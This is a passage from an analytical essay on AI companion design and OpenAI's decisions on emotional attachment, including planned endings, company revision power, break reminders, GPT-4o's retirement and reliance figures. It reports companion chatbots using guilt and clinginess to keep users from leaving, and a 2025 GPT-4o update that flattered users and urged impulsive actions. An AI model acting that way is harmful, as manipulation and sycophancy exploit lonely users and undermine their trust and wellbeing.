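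User autonomy is harder to weigh. An adult may like Sam's company and not want software to nag them about their social life. But people often want something they also wish they wanted less, like a smoker who is trying to quit, and Knox and colleagues warn against serving only the immediate desire. Reminders that users can adjust or turn off seem a fair compromise, whereas a forced lockout would need much better evidence of harm than anyone has. One setting may not suit everyone, and Malfacini calls for more research on how companions' effects vary with culture, sex, age and other factors.

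### Planned endings

Human friendships often fade when people move away or their lives change, but Sam will be available as long as somebody pays for the servers. Knox and colleagues treat this lack of a natural end as one of 18 potentially harmful traits of AI companions. They identify a trait, then trace its possible causes and effects, though they say many of these links are speculative.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Replika user who wrote of wanting to be sure that the companion would not "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever" if the user were no longer around. They also cite an analysis of popular companion apps, which found that the chatbots often answered a goodbye with manipulation, such as appealing to guilt or hinting that the user would miss something.

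*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, describes similar pressure. Companions said they needed their users and that the relationship was irreplaceable, and users felt they had to reassure them. One companion constantly asked a participant to confirm her love. But when another participant told her companion that she would rather go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should and added, "Just reach out to me anytime." Clinginess in companions is therefore avoidable, and companies could test for it before release.

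Knox and colleagues propose that companions default to this more secure manner, react well when users mention other relationships, and have some way of ending. A companion could become more independent over time, or its story could reach a conclusion. The idea of an ending comes partly from Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized virtual pets of the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones found a partner and moved out.

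That might work for a toy, but it fits poorly with another of their recommendations, that companions shouldn't express vulnerability or fear and should reassure users that they feel no distress when offline. If Sam leaves to start a new life, the user can still worry about that imaginary life, and a lonely user might feel abandoned. It seems safer to let the user start the wind-down and to have Sam say honestly that it won't suffer.

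After a gentle ending, a user may also go straight to another companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) therefore recommends that a companion act as a temporary bridge to human relationships, and illustrates this with interface designs. This is close to Malfacini's aim and has the same weakness, which is that software can help someone draft a message to an old friend but can't make the friend reply.

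### The company's power to change a companion

Many users want their companion to stay as it is. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that companies encourage users to expect this while keeping the power to change the companion. After Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from Replika in February 2023, users described companions they had known for months or years as "cold" and "distant".

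According to Lange, the norms of friendship presuppose that each friend's words and actions are their own, and that no outsider can rewrite how either friend behaves or replace one of them while the friendship continues. Sam meets none of these conditions. The firm behind it controls how it behaves, can change that overnight, and can put a different model behind the same name and chat history. If Sam turns cold, its user can't ask whoever made that decision why, as they could with a friend, because they can talk only to Sam.

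Sam's case is worse than the simplest version of this, because the developer can also retire the model that the firm relies on.

Lange accepts such control in itself, since novelists have it over their characters, but objects to designing a product so that people expect commitment from it when nobody in the conversation can be held to that commitment. Lange compares this with a financial firm that scripts every step by which its advisers win clients' trust. The firm still owes those clients something, even with a disclaimer to the contrary. Users' knowledge that Sam is software doesn't remove the objection either, because its memory and warmth are meant to stop that knowledge from governing how they feel. Lange calls the design *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a serious reason against it that other considerations could outweigh.

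If this is right, better behavior alone won't solve the problem. The firm could install all of Malfacini's features in Sam and remove them in the next update. Lange therefore recommends constraints on the company:

- It shouldn't let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is prepared to stand behind what that implies.
- Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect established relationships, and there should be limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
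- Users should get notice of changes in personality, a period in which they can opt out, a copy of their history, and help if the service closes.

Lange accepts that these would reduce the problem but not remove it. The argument also applies, less strongly, to general-purpose assistants. A company that can foresee companion-like use must either steer people away from it or accept the obligations of allowing it.

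### OpenAI's decisions since 2024

OpenAI foresaw such use by August 2024. In the GPT-4o system card, it reported that early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It thought these bonds might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact. It also noted that the model let users interrupt at any time, which would be rude between people, and that long use might influence social norms. These concerns closely resemble Malfacini's points about replacement and moral habits.

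#### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The company said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering people. It attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give high ratings to answers they enjoy, so training on those ratings can make a model bad for its users even if the company doesn't intend it.

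Warmth may cause problems even without obvious flattery. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found that optimizing language models for warmth made them less reliable.

Lange uses the update as an example of a company changing a companion without its users' consent. But withdrawing the update was also such a change, and a good one. A compulsory notice period would have kept the harmful version running longer, so Lange's rule would need an exception for urgent repairs.

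#### Jang's essay

In June 2025 Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, published an essay on relationships between people and AI. Jang expected people's bonds with ChatGPT to deepen, and wanted it to be warm and helpful without appearing to have an inner life. OpenAI would therefore avoid giving it a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death. This goal is more modest than Malfacini's, because limiting what the model pretends to be doesn't by itself lead people back to their friends.

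TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* welcomed OpenAI's interest in the subject but argued that it should have designed for emotional attachment from the start. The article accepted that AI companionship, in moderation, can relieve loneliness, and compared safeguards to the fences around playgrounds.

#### The loss of GPT-4o

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said it judged ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came to do, not by how long they stayed.

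Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Some users mourned the old model, and TechRadar's *People are falling in love with ChatGPT, and that's a major problem* reports that some compared the change to a breakup. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again and said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April because it was too agreeable, and by August customers were complaining that GPT-4o's successor was too cold. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o, which respected their wishes and gave them something like the opt-out that Lange recommends, but also returned the most attached users to that model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

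#### The October 2025 figures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, notes that OpenAI had announced more than 800 million weekly users that year, so the estimate implies roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI looked for attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It had to infer this from conversations, so it could easily miss someone who has dropped all their friends but never mentions it.

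OpenAI also retrained GPT-5 to support users' ties with other people. For example, if someone said they preferred talking to AI, the model should respond kindly but say that it could not replace the people in their life. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. The company said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

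This is a large improvement in the model's responses. However, OpenAI chose the desired behavior, wrote the test and graded the answers. The result also doesn't show whether any user went on to call a friend.

#### Erotic content and advertising

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow mature content for verified adults, including erotic conversations, starting in December. He said that OpenAI should treat adults as adults and that it had reduced the serious mental health risks that had made it cautious. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, replied in the *New York Times* that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had reduced those risks. OpenAI missed the December date, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

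Demand for sexual content almost certainly exists. Public Citizen cites a 2024 analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which it was the second most common use, despite OpenAI's ban. Those logs came from a free service that let people use the model anonymously, so sexual use is probably less common among ordinary customers.

In January 2026 OpenAI decided to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that this creates the same incentives that degraded social media, in a product that many Europeans already use for emotional support and relationship advice. OpenAI had already said that it would not optimize for time spent or sell conversations to advertisers, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Even if it keeps those promises, it will earn more when people use ChatGPT more, which worsens the problem of lost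 revenue that Malfacini describes.

#### Younger users

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which among other things let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Knox and colleagues link the company's plans for these controls and for age checks to lawsuits and the bad publicity around them. By October 2026 OpenAI also had a separate ChatGPT for Teens, but none of these measures changed anything for adults.

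### How the practice compares with the advice

| Advice | OpenAI's practice with ChatGPT | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage contact with people (Malfacini; Knox and colleagues) | Trains the model to support human relationships, mainly when a user shows signs of reliance | Adopted |
| Show time spent (Malfacini) | Suggests breaks in long sessions, but the reminders give no running total | Partly adopted |
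| Reinforce considerate behavior (Malfacini) | No known feature with this aim | Absent |
| Let users wind a relationship down (Malfacini; Knox and colleagues) | Lets users delete chats and memories, but offers nothing gradual | Absent |
| Prepare users for the end of a product (Knox and colleagues; Lange) | Removed GPT-4o abruptly in 2025, then gave notice in 2026 | Partly adopted |
| Have outsiders review changes in personality (Lange) | No known requirement | Absent |
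| Limit earnings from intimate disclosures (Lange) | Promises to keep ads away from some sensitive subjects | Partly adopted |

OpenAI has mostly adopted the least demanding measures. It can easily add a sentence encouraging someone to see friends, and users can easily dismiss a break reminder. A wind-down feature would require the company to treat some customers as people in a relationship with its product, which is hard to reconcile with selling a general assistant. OpenAI might also reasonably worry that such a feature would make the relationship seem more real.

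OpenAI can also withdraw any of these measures. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) observe that leading providers, and OpenAI in particular, appear to have strengthened their self-regulation after a series of tragedies involving companion chatbots. That is welcome, but an adult who relies on the break reminders has no obvious way to make OpenAI keep them.

The overlap with Malfacini's advice does not show that it influenced OpenAI. OpenAI had published similar concerns in the GPT-4o system card more than a year before the paper's journal issue, so either could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on the same earlier research. Social media apps had also been suggesting breaks for years. Jang signed the 2025 essay and Altman announced the plan for erotic content, but no known document records whether anyone consulted Malfacini on either, or what Malfacini advised.
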